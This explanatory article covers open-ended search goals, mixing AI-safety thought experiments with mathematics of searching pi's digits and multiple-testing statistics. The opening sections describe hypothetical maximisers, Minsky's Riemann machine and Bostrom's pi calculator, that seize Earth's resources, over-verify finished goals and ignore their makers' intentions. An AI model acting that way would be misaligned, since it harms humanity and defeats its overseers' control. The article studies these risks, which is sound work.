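# Open-ended search goals and unbounded resource use

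## What an open-ended search goal is

An open-ended search goal rewards an agent for finding something but doesn't specify when to give up. The target may be a proof, a counterexample, a signal from space or a pattern in a long string of digits. The goal looks harmless if the agent finds the target early. But if the target is extremely rare, out of physical reach or absent, the agent can keep searching as long as it has resources, and it has a reason to gather more if there is no penalty for effort.

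In this literature, an agent is anything, such as a person or a computer program, that chooses actions according to what it expects them to bring about. Saying that an agent "wants" an outcome means only that it picks actions that make the outcome more likely. Its utility function assigns each outcome a number, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. For example, an action with a 10% chance of an outcome worth 50 and a 90% chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 5. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

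*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes a simple maximiser in a deterministic world. The agent considers every sequence of actions open to it and takes the one whose final state has the greatest utility. It can always choose an action called HALT, but it stops only when no other course leads to a better final state. In this model, the time and energy a course uses don't affect the agent's choice unless they change something that the utility function covers.

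A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues only as a means to a final goal. The success condition is the state of the world, or the report, that earns the agent its reward. Resources are the computing power, energy, matter, money and time the agent can use for more searching or checking. An open-ended search goal has a success condition but no instruction to stop if that condition stays unmet.

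### Minsky's machine and Bostrom's calculator

The oldest well-known example comes from Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, who once suggested that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all of Earth's resources to make more powerful supercomputers. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, is that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

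The suggestion is known mostly through retellings. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report it in their standard textbook on artificial intelligence, and the passage appears in *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies risks from AI. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that the computers would let the machine search through proofs more efficiently. In *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on a website for alignment researchers, the machine converts the whole solar system into computing hardware, killing humanity. That entry credits the idea only "possibly" to Minsky. The scale varies, but in every version the proof is the final goal and the computers are a means to it.

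Russell and Norvig conclude that even a program meant only to play chess or prove theorems needs safeguards once it can learn and alter itself. This is correct but incomplete. Learning and self-alteration affect how much of the Earth such a machine could take over. Its reason for doing so comes from its goal, under which only proofs have value and there is no reason to keep the planet intact.

Minsky's machine would have its answer by now, since a mathematician working with AI proved the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the proof by computer and certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). So the search did have an end, but for 167 years nobody working on it could tell how far away the end was, or whether there was one.

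The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the other founding example: an artificial intelligence whose only fundamental goal is to calculate decimals of pi indefinitely. He used it to argue that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very capable machine need not share any human values. He thought a machine with such a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Although the goal seems unrelated to people, Bostrom argued that in many situations the machine would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources, and that it would turn against humans if it expected to calculate more decimals that way. This is an example of what he calls instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different final goals to call for the same means.

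Bostrom's calculator can never finish, because every decimal counts toward its goal and there is always another to compute, so its unbounded resource use is easy to explain. Minsky's machine, which needs only a single proof, shows that even a finite request can lead to unbounded resource use.

### Found, ruled out or unresolved

A search is resolved when the agent finds the target or someone proves that the target does not exist. Until then it is unresolved, and it may remain so forever.

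Suppose that at the start of 2026 one agent was looking for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and another was looking for a counterexample, a nontrivial zero off the critical line. Both searches were unresolved until the November proof, which supplied what the first agent was looking for and showed that no counterexample exists. The second agent could never have established this by checking zeros, because there are infinitely many and finding some on the line leaves the rest open.

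An open-ended search goal can be written as a short procedure. The agent examines one place after another until it finds the target, then reports it and halts. The procedure has no step for a proof that the target is absent, but such a proof would remove a maximiser's reason to look, because no prospect of reward would remain. An agent that doubts the proof would still have a slight reason to look. Until the target is found or proved absent, success remains possible, and the only instruction that applies is to examine the next place. The agent cannot tell whether it will eventually find the target.

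A clever agent may well realise that its makers never meant it to search forever, and it might even predict to the hour when they would have called the search off. Neither would give it a reason to stop unless its utility function gave some weight to their wishes. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, discusses a similar case in which people ask a machine to make them smile. The machine knows what they meant, but its goal is still only to make them smile.

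### The digit search

A small example makes this precise. An agent earns a reward for reporting where a run of *k* sevens begins in the decimal digits of pi. It checks starting positions in order, and each step tests whether the digit at one position and the *k* − 1 digits after it are all sevens. Five symbols describe the agent's situation.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the search for 12 sevens |
|---|---|---|
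| *p* | Prior probability that the target exists | Close to 1 |
| *h* | Chance that one search step finds it, if it exists | About 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion |
| *R* | Reward for a correct report | Any positive number; 1 will do |
| *c* | Cost of one step, in the same units as *R* | Whatever the utility function subtracts for testing a position, possibly 0 |
| *n* | Number of steps taken | Starting positions tested so far |

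The digits of pi are fixed, so *p* and *h* measure the agent's uncertainty, not randomness in pi. The value of *h* comes from treating unexamined digits as random, so each digit has a one in ten chance of being a seven, and twelve in a row have a one in 10¹² chance of all being sevens.

Before it has looked anywhere, the agent can expect its first step to be worth

*p* × *h* × *R* − *c*.

Stopping is worth zero. If *c* is also zero, the step is worth more than stopping whenever *p*, *h* and *R* are positive, however small. Failures lower the agent's estimate of the probability that the target exists, but no finite number of them brings it to zero, since infinitely many positions always remain untested. One more step is therefore still worth more than stopping, whether *n* = 10 or *n* = 10¹⁵ steps have failed.

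The electricity bill for a search is part of *c* only if the agent's own utility function counts it. One reader of *Superintelligence 12* protested in the comments that a maximising machine would never stop optimising and that no one would pay its electricity bill. That bill falls on the owner, who can cut the power. This is a real limit, but it comes from outside the goal. *c* also includes whatever an agent with other things to do gives up with each hour of searching. The difficult case is an agent that has nothing else to do, because it gives up nothing by continuing to search.

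Three versions of the search behave very differently.

A run of twelve sevens in the decimal digits of pi is within reach. *A050286*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, puts the start of the first run of at least 12 sevens at decimal place 368,299,898,266. This is somewhat earlier than average, since a search through random digits would need about a trillion positions. Yee and Kondo's *12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi* describes a 2013 computation that went far past this point on a single machine in about 94 days. The longest run in the encyclopedia entry has 15 sevens and starts near decimal place 47 trillion.

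Each extra digit makes a string about ten times rarer. *The Pi-Search Page*, a website that looks up strings in pi, gives the chance that a particular string occurs in the first 100 million decimals: 63% for eight digits, 9.5% for nine and just under 1% for ten. Going from a run of 12 sevens to a run of 130 adds 118 digits, which lowers *h* to about 10⁻¹³⁰. At Yee and Kondo's pace, computing 10¹³⁰ decimals would take roughly 10¹¹⁶ years. The run probably exists anyway, and it certainly does if pi is a normal number, meaning that every block of *k* digits appears in its expansion as often as expected in random digits. An agent could therefore be nearly sure that its target exists and have no realistic hope of reaching it, yet with *c* = 0 the calculation would still come out in favour of another step.

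**A message.** The agent must report a meaningful pattern, but nobody has specified in advance what would count as one. Carl Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985) ends with such a find. Far out in the base-11 digits of pi, a computer finds a string of zeros and ones that forms a circle when arranged in a square. Readers can see at once that this is a message, but no one could have written down *k* before the find. Without a description of the target, neither *p* nor *h* has a definite value. The agent does not know how rare its target is, and it may not know when it has succeeded.

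### What a goal asks for and what it makes the agent spend

A request for twelve sevens or for one proof of the Riemann hypothesis is bounded, because a single report satisfies it and a second would earn nothing. This does not guarantee that the agent will use a bounded amount of resources, and the unresolved search is only one reason.

The other reason appears after the goal has been met. Bostrom imagined a maximiser with the very limited final goal of making 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, the agent can use spare resources to test repeatedly that there really are 32 and that all of them meet the specification. The benefit of each further test shrinks steeply, but as long as testing has no relevant downside and no alternative has a higher expected utility, the agent keeps testing and keeps acquiring resources to test with. Over-verification means using more and more resources in this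 way to check that a goal already met has really been met. *Superintelligence 12* uses the same example with ten paperclips and classes it, together with the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe, as "infrastructure profusion", Bostrom's name for an outcome in which a machine turns most resources into infrastructure to humanity's detriment.

The doubt that drives it can be reasonable. An agent that reports decimal 368,299,898,266 could be wrong, because computers make mistakes. Hard-drive errors interrupted Yee and Kondo's computation five times, and they had to fix a software bug before continuing. They also ran a check with a different formula, which took 46 hours. Mathematicians checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis more thoroughly. Within about a day of its release, dozens of people had compiled its 17 million lines of code, two independent tools had compared the theorem with the accepted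 statement of the hypothesis, and several proof-checking programs had gone through the argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities then declared full confidence and congratulated the author. They had other things to do, and the remaining doubt was too small to justify more of their time. A maximiser that cares only about whether the proof is correct, and gives up nothing it values by checking again, would keep checking however small the doubt became.

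A goal can also limit the resources an agent uses without limiting the result. With the goal "Compute as many decimals of pi as you can with one kilowatt-hour of electricity", more decimals are always better, but the agent's electricity use is capped, provided that its utility function rules out using a second kilowatt-hour. The goal "Find 12 sevens" requires only one number but doesn't limit resources. If *c* = 0, an agent with that goal has a use for more computers both before and after it reaches decimal 368,299,898,266.

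## Whether the pattern exists and can be reached

Nobody has found a run of 130 sevens in pi or proved that one exists. Mathematicians expect one to exist because they expect pi to be a normal number. Whether an agent could reach such a run is much easier to determine.

### Normal numbers

A number is normal in base 10 if every block of *k* digits appears in its decimals with a limiting frequency of 10⁻ᵏ. This frequency is the number of times the block appears in the first *N* decimals, overlaps included, divided by *N*, in the limit as *N* grows. In the long run, each single digit therefore makes up a tenth of the decimals, each pair of digits begins at one position in a hundred, and a block of 12 sevens begins at one position in a trillion. A number that is normal in every base from 2 upwards is absolutely normal.

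The French mathematician Émile Borel introduced the idea in 1909 and proved that almost all real numbers are absolutely normal. "Almost all" means that a number picked at random between 0 and 1 is absolutely normal with probability 1. The decimals of such a number behave like rolls of a fair ten-sided die, so by the law of large numbers the chance that a given block misses its proper frequency is zero. The same is true in every other base. All the blocks in all the bases can be put in a single list, so the chance that any of them misses its proper frequency is still zero. Every fraction is an exception, because its decimals end or repeat.

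Borel's theorem gives only weak support for the normality of pi, because pi is not a randomly chosen number. That support also depends on measuring sets of numbers by probability. *Transcendence Meets Normality* (Manai, 2026) points out that by a different standard of size, used in topology, the normal numbers are the exceptional ones.

Mathematicians have proved normality for numbers they constructed for the purpose. David Champernowne proved in 1933 that 0.123456789101112…, formed by writing the positive integers in order, is normal in base 10. Arthur Copeland and Paul Erdős proved the same in 1946 for the number formed this way from the primes. Henri Lebesgue and Wacław Sierpiński independently constructed the first absolutely normal numbers. Manai compares this work to finding hay in a haystack, because nearly every number is normal, yet it is hard to produce one and prove that it is.

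In Champernowne's number, an agent can calculate where a run of sevens starts with hardly any searching. The integers 7,777,777 and 7,777,778 are adjacent and give 13 sevens in a row, and no earlier run has as many as 12. Counting the digits of all the smaller integers shows that the run starts at decimal 53,333,329. By the same arithmetic, the first run of 130 sevens starts near decimal 5 × 10⁶⁷. No computer could write out that many decimals, but an agent could calculate the exact position quickly. Nobody knows a rule that would allow this shortcut for pi.

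For the digit search, it is enough that pi contains every finite block of digits at least once, which is a weaker property than normality. For example, write out the integers in order and put *n* zeros after each integer *n*, giving 0.10200300040000…. This number contains every block, including every run of sevens, because it contains every integer. It is not normal, because the frequency of zeros approaches 100%. An agent looking for 130 consecutive sevens needs even less, because only that block has to appear in pi.

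### What mathematicians have proved about pi

Neither property is known to hold for pi. Bailey and Borwein wrote in *Pi Day Is Upon Us Again and We Still Do Not Know* (2014) that nobody had proved pi normal in any base. Johann Lambert proved in 1761 that pi is irrational, so its decimals never settle into a repeating cycle, and at least two of the ten digits must appear infinitely often. Nobody has proved that seven is one of them, so existing proofs don't rule out a last seven in pi.

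One possible route to a proof comes from chaos theory. Berkeley Lab (2001) reported that David Bailey and Richard Crandall had shown that pi is normal in base 2 if a conjecture they call "Hypothesis A" holds. The conjecture concerns sequences that should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even a proof of the conjecture would not settle the search for sevens, because some numbers are normal in base 2 but not in base 10. *An Empirical Approach to the Normality of π* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2012) cites a theorem of Wolfgang Schmidt for this result.

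Mathematicians have also failed to prove much weaker claims about digits. Erdős conjectured that every power of 2 beyond 2⁸ contains at least one digit 2 when written in base 3. In *Ternary Digits of Powers of Two*, Ren and Roettger (2025) checked the first million powers and found all three digits almost equally common overall, each within 0.001 percentage points of a third, but the conjecture was still open when they wrote.

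What is known about the normality of pi could change quickly. In a paper dated September 23, 2026, Manai described the question as "wide open", and Campbell (2026), in *Abelian-normal decimal expansions*, called it a major open problem. Campbell used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Pro, to help construct a number that passes a weakened test of normality but fails the full one, so AI is already contributing to research in this area. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came two months after Manai's paper. A proof that pi is normal would also have been major news, and none seems to have appeared by early December.

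### What the computed decimals show

People have looked for irregularities in pi for a long time, and the first one they suspected was a shortage of sevens. William Shanks published 607 decimals in 1853, after calculating by hand for two and a half years. *The Afterlife of Pi* (Samora, 2026) recounts that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan noticed only 44 sevens among them, where about 61 would be expected. That is a little over two standard deviations below average, which is unremarkable when any of the ten digits could have shown such a gap. Shanks had also made a mistake, and only his first 527 decimals were right.

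The current record is 314 trillion decimals of pi. Yee's *y-cruncher*, the web page for the program that did the calculation, lists it as completed on November 19, 2025, and still had it as the record in late October 2026. The technology site StorageReview ran the program on a single server for nearly 110 days, according to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026).

The most direct test of normality is to count blocks of digits. Trueb (2016), in *Digit Statistics of the First π^e Trillion Decimal Digits of π*, counted every block of one, two and three digits in 22.4 trillion decimals, and did the same in base 16. None of the roughly 5,500 frequencies was more than four standard deviations from its expected value. With random digits, a table of that size would contain such an outlier only about one time in three, so the result is what normality would predict.

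In *Can π generate itself?*, Razeto and Rossi (2026) used all 314 trillion decimals as a source of random numbers. They cut the decimals into groups of 14 and read each group as the two coordinates of a point in a square. If the points are spread evenly, the share that falls inside a quarter circle is pi/4. About 22.4 trillion points gave an estimate for pi of 3.14159313, 1.4 standard errors from the true value. They also tested whether the seven-digit coordinates were evenly distributed and found no bias.

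The 2012 study by Bailey, Borwein and colleagues is harder to assess. They tested nearly 16 trillion binary digits of pi and found that all blocks of up to five digits had frequencies within the range they had set for a normal string. This part is sound. They then used the gaps between successive 1s to estimate the credibility of the claim that pi is not normal, and arrived at about 10⁻³⁰⁶⁴, which they called "incredible".

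The study's probability figure deserves little weight. The calculation assumes that pi is normal and finds how probable the observed gaps would then be, which is different from the probability that pi is normal. A very small value would, if anything, count against normality. The value is so small because the model makes long gaps far too common. Under the model, about one gap in 1.3 billion should exceed 42 places, compared with one in 4.4 trillion for fair coin tosses. The longest gap in the data was about 42 places, close to what coin tosses would produce. The bits of pi therefore look random, but the study gives no reliable estimate of how likely pi is to be normal.

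All these tests can only cover short blocks. There are 100 trillion different blocks of 14 digits, so each appears about three times on average in 314 trillion decimals. Most blocks of 16 digits don't appear at all, so nobody can compare their frequencies, and blocks of 130 digits are far out of range. Normality also depends on the whole expansion, so no finite number of initial digits can determine whether pi is normal. For example, replacing every seven after the first 314 trillion decimals of pi with an eight would produce a number that passes every test anyone has run on pi but isn't normal.

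### How long the wait should be

If the decimals of pi do behave like random digits, it is possible to work out how many an agent should expect to examine. Let *E*ₖ be the average number of random digits needed to complete a run of *k* sevens. The agent must first complete a run of *k* − 1, which takes *E*ₖ₋₁ digits on average, and then look at one more. With probability 1/10 that digit is a seven and the run is complete. With probability 9/10 it is something else and the agent has to start again from nothing. Therefore

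*E*ₖ = *E*ₖ₋₁ + 1 + (9/10)*E*ₖ, which simplifies to *E*ₖ = 10(*E*ₖ₋₁ + 1).

Starting from *E*₀ = 0, this gives 10, 110, 1,110 and so on, and in general

*E*ₖ = 10(10ᵏ − 1)/9.

For *k* = 12 the expected wait is 1,111,111,111,110 digits, or about 1.1 trillion. Blocks of 12 sevens occur with a frequency of one in 10¹², but the expected wait is longer than a trillion digits because the blocks can overlap. A run of 13 sevens, for example, contains two of them, and this clustering leaves longer stretches without any. A block such as 123456789 cannot overlap with itself, so its expected wait is exactly a billion digits, compared with about 1.11 billion for nine sevens.

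New clumps begin at about 0.9 positions in every 10ᵏ, since the digit before the first seven must be something other than a seven. The number of clumps in *N* digits then roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare events, and the chance of finding none is about

exp(−0.9*N*/10ᵏ).

Simply Statistics' *π day special* (2015) gives a similar approximation for where 123456789 should appear in pi. The first run of 12 sevens begins at decimal 368,299,898,266, and the chance of finding one by that point was about 28%. An agent that searched 1.1 trillion random digits would still have a 37% chance of finding nothing.

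| Run of sevens, *k* | Expected wait in digits | Chance of a run in 314 trillion random digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.1 × 10¹² | Almost exactly 1 |
| 14 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 94% |
| 15 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 25% |
| 16 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 2.8% |
| 130 | 1.1 × 10¹³⁰ | About 3 × 10⁻¹¹⁶ |

Finding 130 sevens in a row would take too long for any computer. In 2002 the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated how much computing the universe could have done since the Big Bang. Quantum mechanics limits how many distinct states a system can pass through each second, and the limit depends on the system's energy. Lloyd applied this limit to all the energy within the distance light has had time to travel and got a maximum of about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations. If each operation had tested a new position in pi, the chance of finding 130 sevens would be about one in 11 billion. That many operations would be about enough to find a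 run of 120.

Lloyd's estimate covers only the past, and a future agent might have more time. But each additional seven makes the wait ten times longer, so even a thousand times Lloyd's capacity would add only three sevens. Skipping ahead would not help either. Bailey and Borwein describe a formula, discovered in 1996, that gives distant binary or base-16 digits of pi without computing the earlier ones. Ed Karrels used this method in 2013 to compute 26 base-16 digits starting at position one quadrillion. An agent with an equally good formula for decimal digits could start at any position, but it would have no reason to think one unexamined place more likely than another, and it would have just as many places to test.

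### Finding the run and ruling it out

One example proves that a run exists, and anyone can check it by recomputing the digits at that position. Failing to find a run never proves that there is none, so the agent would need an argument that covers all the decimals at once. Such an argument is easy for some numbers, but none is known for pi. For example, Joseph Liouville constructed the number 0.110001000…, which has a 1 at positions 1, 2, 6, 24 and so on through the factorials, and a 0 everywhere else, so it contains no sevens.

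A program that carries out the digit search halts if and only if the run exists. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that applies the method to its own code and then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "halts" and halting if the answer is "never halts". The method would be wrong about this program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use the same construction in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* to show that no general method can verify whether an arbitrary AI program always meets a given standard.

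Turing's theorem shows that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it halts. It leaves open what can be known about any one program, so people are mistaken when they take it to mean that a search like this one is undecidable. There is a program that correctly answers, for every *k*, whether pi contains a run of *k* sevens. A run of sevens contains runs of every shorter length, so either pi has runs of all lengths or it has a longest run, of some length *K*. In the first case, a program that always prints "yes" is correct. In the second, the correct program prints "yes" up to *K* and "no" beyond it. Nobody knows which of these programs is the correct one.

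An agent could search for the run and for a proof of its absence at the same time. Proofs are finite strings of symbols, so a program can list them in order of length and check each one against a fixed set of axioms, testing another position of pi after each check. The search ends if the run exists or if the axioms can prove that it doesn't. If pi has no such run and the axioms cannot prove this, the search goes on forever.

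Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that gaps of this kind are unavoidable. Any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine can check, leaves some statements undecided. One example involves a program that searches all the proofs from the axioms for a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program never halts, but the axioms cannot prove that it never halts.

Nobody has given a reason to think that the existence of a run of 130 sevens in pi is undecidable, meaning that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove it. If it were undecidable, the run would not exist, because any such run could be proved to exist by calculating the digits at its position. An agent that learned the question was undecidable could therefore conclude that its search would never succeed.

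Restricting the claim to the first *N* decimals makes it decidable, and a designer can restrict a goal in the same way. Anyone with access to the published files of the first 314 trillion decimals, which total more than 130 terabytes, can find out whether they contain a run of 16 sevens by going through them once. If the search finds no such run, that proves there is none in those decimals. But a question can be decidable even when nobody could ever finish the search, as with the same procedure for *N* = 10¹³⁰. Melo and colleagues discuss a similar gap for computers in general. A real machine has finite memory, so its behaviour is decidable in principle, but an exhaustive check would take a much larger machine.

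### Patterns that must appear

Some patterns are guaranteed to turn up in any sequence, random or not. Ramsey theory is the study of such guarantees. Its best-known example is that any six people include three who all know each other or three who are all strangers.

Bartel van der Waerden proved a theorem of this kind in 1927 that applies to digits. For any length *m*, there is a number *N* such that every string of *N* decimal digits has *m* equally spaced positions with the same digit. In a simpler case that considers only whether digits are odd or even, any nine digits in a row must include three equally spaced ones that are all odd or all even. The first nine decimals of pi are 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5 and 3, and the third, fourth and fifth are all odd.

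Unlike an agent looking for a run of sevens, an agent rewarded for finding *m* equally spaced copies of the same digit would have *p* = 1 from the start and would know a point by which it must succeed. But it cannot choose the digit, because the theorem holds for every possible string, including one with no sevens. The guaranteed point may also be too far away to put a practical limit on the search. Timothy Gowers proved a general bound in 2001 that greatly improves on earlier ones, but for ten digits it is still vastly larger than 10¹³⁰.

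### A probability for a fixed fact

The digits of pi are fixed, so it may seem wrong for the agent to give a run of 130 sevens a probability *p* between 0 and 1. Standard probability theory makes the problem worse, because it requires an agent to give probability 1 to anything that follows logically from what it is certain of. The definition of pi determines every digit, so an agent that knows the definition should already be certain of them all.

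No real agent can satisfy this requirement, because working out consequences takes time. A calculation the agent has not done can be treated like an experiment it has not run. Before anyone computes the 10³⁰th decimal digit of pi, one in ten is a sensible probability that it is a seven. An agent that accepted bets at those odds on many uncomputed digits would expect to roughly break even. Once it had computed a digit, its probability that the digit is a seven would move to 0 or 1. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI developed this idea into a formal theory called logical induction. In their model, probabilities for mathematical statements are prices in a market, and no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

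General claims about pi can have probabilities as well. *Bayesian Evidence Accumulation in Experimental Mathematics* (Gronau and Wagenmakers, 2016) compared the hypothesis that all ten digits are equally frequent in pi with a rival on which any combination of frequencies was equally likely beforehand. The first 100 million digits were 1.86 × 10³⁰ times more probable on the first hypothesis. An agent should multiply its prior odds by this ratio, called the Bayes factor. An agent that initially thought equal frequencies a million times less likely than the rival would still end up almost certain of them. Against a rival that made nearly equal frequencies likely beforehand, the factor was smaller but still 1.92 × 10²².

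These figures apply only to single digits and to the two rival hypotheses that Gronau and Wagenmakers chose. Consider the hypothesis that pi's decimals look random up to decimal 10⁴⁰ and contain no sevens after that. It predicts the first 100 million digits exactly as well as normality does, so the evidence doesn't favor either one. The reason to reject it is that it is arbitrary. Nothing known about pi singles out that digit or that place, and someone could propose endless variations with other digits and places.

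The value of *p* for 130 sevens therefore depends on judgement as well as data. A value very close to 1 is reasonable, though no formula yields it, because Borel's theorem supports it, the tests have found no irregularities and no known mechanism would prevent such a run. If the agent tested 314 trillion positions and found nothing, *p* should fall by less than one part in 10¹¹⁵, since a search that short would almost certainly fail even if the run exists.

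## How a real pattern is told from a chance one

An agent needs to tell real patterns from chance ones when it must report a message that nobody has described in advance. Any long string of random digits contains coincidences, and an agent that looks hard enough will find some that seem meaningful. An agent whose goal is to find 12 sevens in a row doesn't have this problem, because the run at decimal 368,299,898,266 earns the full reward even if it is there by chance.

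If pi is normal, the text of *Hamlet* appears somewhere in its decimals, in any numerical code. A message would therefore be remarkable only if it turned up much sooner than chance predicts. The usual test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is nothing to find, here that the decimals behave like random digits. The p-value of a find is the probability that random digits would give a result at least as striking. (It is unrelated to *p*, the agent's prior probability that its target exists.) The agent sets a significance level *a*, often 0.05, and reports a find when the p-value is no higher than *a*. With *a* at 0.05, a single test of random digits leads to a false report at most 5% of the time.

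### Many tests and the six nines

An agent that tests many patterns has many chances to be wrong. Suppose it runs *m* independent tests on random digits, each with a chance *a* of a false hit. The chance that none of them gives a false hit is (1 − *a*)ᵐ, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *a*)ᵐ.

If the tests are independent and each has a chance *a* = 0.05 of a false hit, the chance of at least one false hit passes one half at 14 tests. With 1,000 tests, the agent should expect about 50 false hits, and its chance of getting none is 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²³.

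The best-known coincidence in pi is a run of six nines that begins at decimal 762. It is called the "Feynman point", after a story that the physicist Richard Feynman wanted to recite pi up to there and end with "and so on", as if the nines continued forever. How surprising the run is depends on which other runs would have seemed just as surprising. The chance that random digits contain six nines in a row starting at or before decimal 762 is about 0.9 × 762/10⁶, or 0.07%, using the same count of clumps as for the sevens. But nobody had picked nines beforehand, and six threes would have become just as famous, so the relevant figure is the chance of a run of any digit, which is ten times higher, about 0.7%.

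Blocks other than runs can also seem striking. Three digits followed by the same three digits, as in 427427, have about a 50% chance of appearing somewhere in the first 762 decimals of a random number. If six-digit palindromes such as 427724 count too, the chance of at least one block of either kind is about 75%. Pi contains 305305, starting at decimal 365, and a reader looking for patterns could also find meaning in 365 being the number of days in a year.

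These blocks are less striking than six nines, but many other patterns could stand out, such as 123456, the opening digits of other famous constants, or the reader's date of birth. The calculation has to include every pattern that would have impressed the reader, even those the reader didn't think of before looking. Nobody can list them all, so the chance of finding "something as striking as six nines" has no exact value.

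### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. If each of *m* tests has at most an *a*/*m* chance of a false hit, the chance of any false hit is therefore at most *a*, even if the tests are not independent. For 1,000 tests and an overall level of 0.05, a p-value must be 0.00005 or lower to count as significant.

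Multiplying each p-value by the number of tests has the same effect as dividing the significance threshold by that number. For example, the shortage of sevens that De Morgan noticed in Shanks's decimals of pi has a p-value of about 0.024 by itself, but 0.24 after correction for all ten digits.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false hit, which is stricter than many searches need. A company that screens thousands of chemicals for possible drugs can tolerate some false hits, because later tests will weed them out. Benjamini and Hochberg's *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995) therefore proposed limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported hits that are due to chance. If the agent reports nothing, this share counts as zero.

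To keep the rate at or below a limit *q*, the agent sorts its *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th p-value is at most *q* × *i*/*m*. It then reports the find with that p-value and every find with a smaller one. A cutoff of *t* should let through at most about *m* × *t* finds by chance. If *i* finds pass, the false share is roughly *m* × *t*/*i*, and the procedure picks the largest cutoff that keeps this estimate within *q*.

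Benjamini and Hochberg applied the procedure to a trial that compared two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. One part of the trial made 15 comparisons of complications and deaths. These are the six smallest p-values, with *q* = 0.05:

| Rank *i* | p-value | Bonferroni limit, 0.05/15 | Benjamini-Hochberg limit, 0.05 × *i*/15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
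| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0167 |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0033 | 0.0200 |

The other nine p-values are also above their limits. With no correction, nine of the 15 comparisons would pass at 0.05. Three pass with the Bonferroni correction, and these concern allergic reactions and bleeding. With the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a fourth also passes, the reduction in deaths.

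For an agent looking for messages in pi, controlling the false discovery rate may help less than it seems to. If there are no real patterns, every report is false, so the false discovery rate is the chance that the agent reports anything. The procedure then gives the same protection as Bonferroni. If there are many real but dull patterns, it gives less protection against an exciting false one, because the agent could report 19 dull patterns along with it and still keep its false share at 5%.

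### A budget for error

Both methods require the agent to know *m*, but an agent with an open-ended goal doesn't know how many tests it will run. *Alpha-Investing* (Foster and Stine, 2008) solves this by giving the agent a small budget of permitted error, called "alpha-wealth", of say 0.05. For each test, the agent chooses a level *a* low enough that the possible loss doesn't exceed its remaining budget. If the test finds nothing, the agent loses *a*/(1 − *a*), which is slightly more than *a*. If the test succeeds, the agent gains up to 0.05, which it can use for later tests.

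Suppose the agent risks a tenth of its remaining budget on each test. After 10 tests that find nothing, it has 0.017 left, and after 100 it has about 0.0000013. The budget never reaches zero, so the agent can keep testing forever, but each failed test raises the strength of evidence it needs to report a pattern. The method limits the expected number of false reports divided by the expected number of all reports, which Foster and Stine describe as a weaker criterion than the false discovery rate itself.

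The agent could also fix its significance levels in advance, for example by running test number *t* at the level 0.05 × 6/(π²*t*²). The sum of 1/*t*² over all positive integers is π²/6, so the levels add up to 0.05 over an infinite series of tests. By the union bound, the chance of even one false hit is then at most 5%, however long the search lasts. The levels shrink quickly, and test number 10¹² needs a p-value of at most 3 × 10⁻²⁶. If the agent knew from the start that it would run 10¹² tests, the Bonferroni correction would require only 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for each.

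### Repeated looks at one pattern

Even with a single hypothesis, an agent can produce a false hit by retesting whenever new digits arrive. Suppose it counts sevens in random digits and stops as soon as their share is 1.96 standard deviations from one in ten. Each look has about a 5% chance of a false hit, and the chance of at least one grows with every look. The statistician Klim McPherson calculated in 1974 that ten looks at accumulating data raise the overall rate to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. For ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings the overall rate back to 5%.

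If there is no limit on the number of looks, a false hit is certain. Herbert Robbins pointed this out in 1952, and Frank Anscombe called the practice "sampling to a foregone conclusion" two years later. The reason is a theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm. Let *z* be the distance, in standard deviations, between the count of sevens in the first *n* random digits and its expected value. With probability 1, *z* goes beyond any boundary slightly lower than

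√(2 ln ln *n*)

infinitely many times, in both directions, and beyond any slightly higher boundary only finitely many times. This expression grows without limit, so *z* must eventually pass any fixed threshold.

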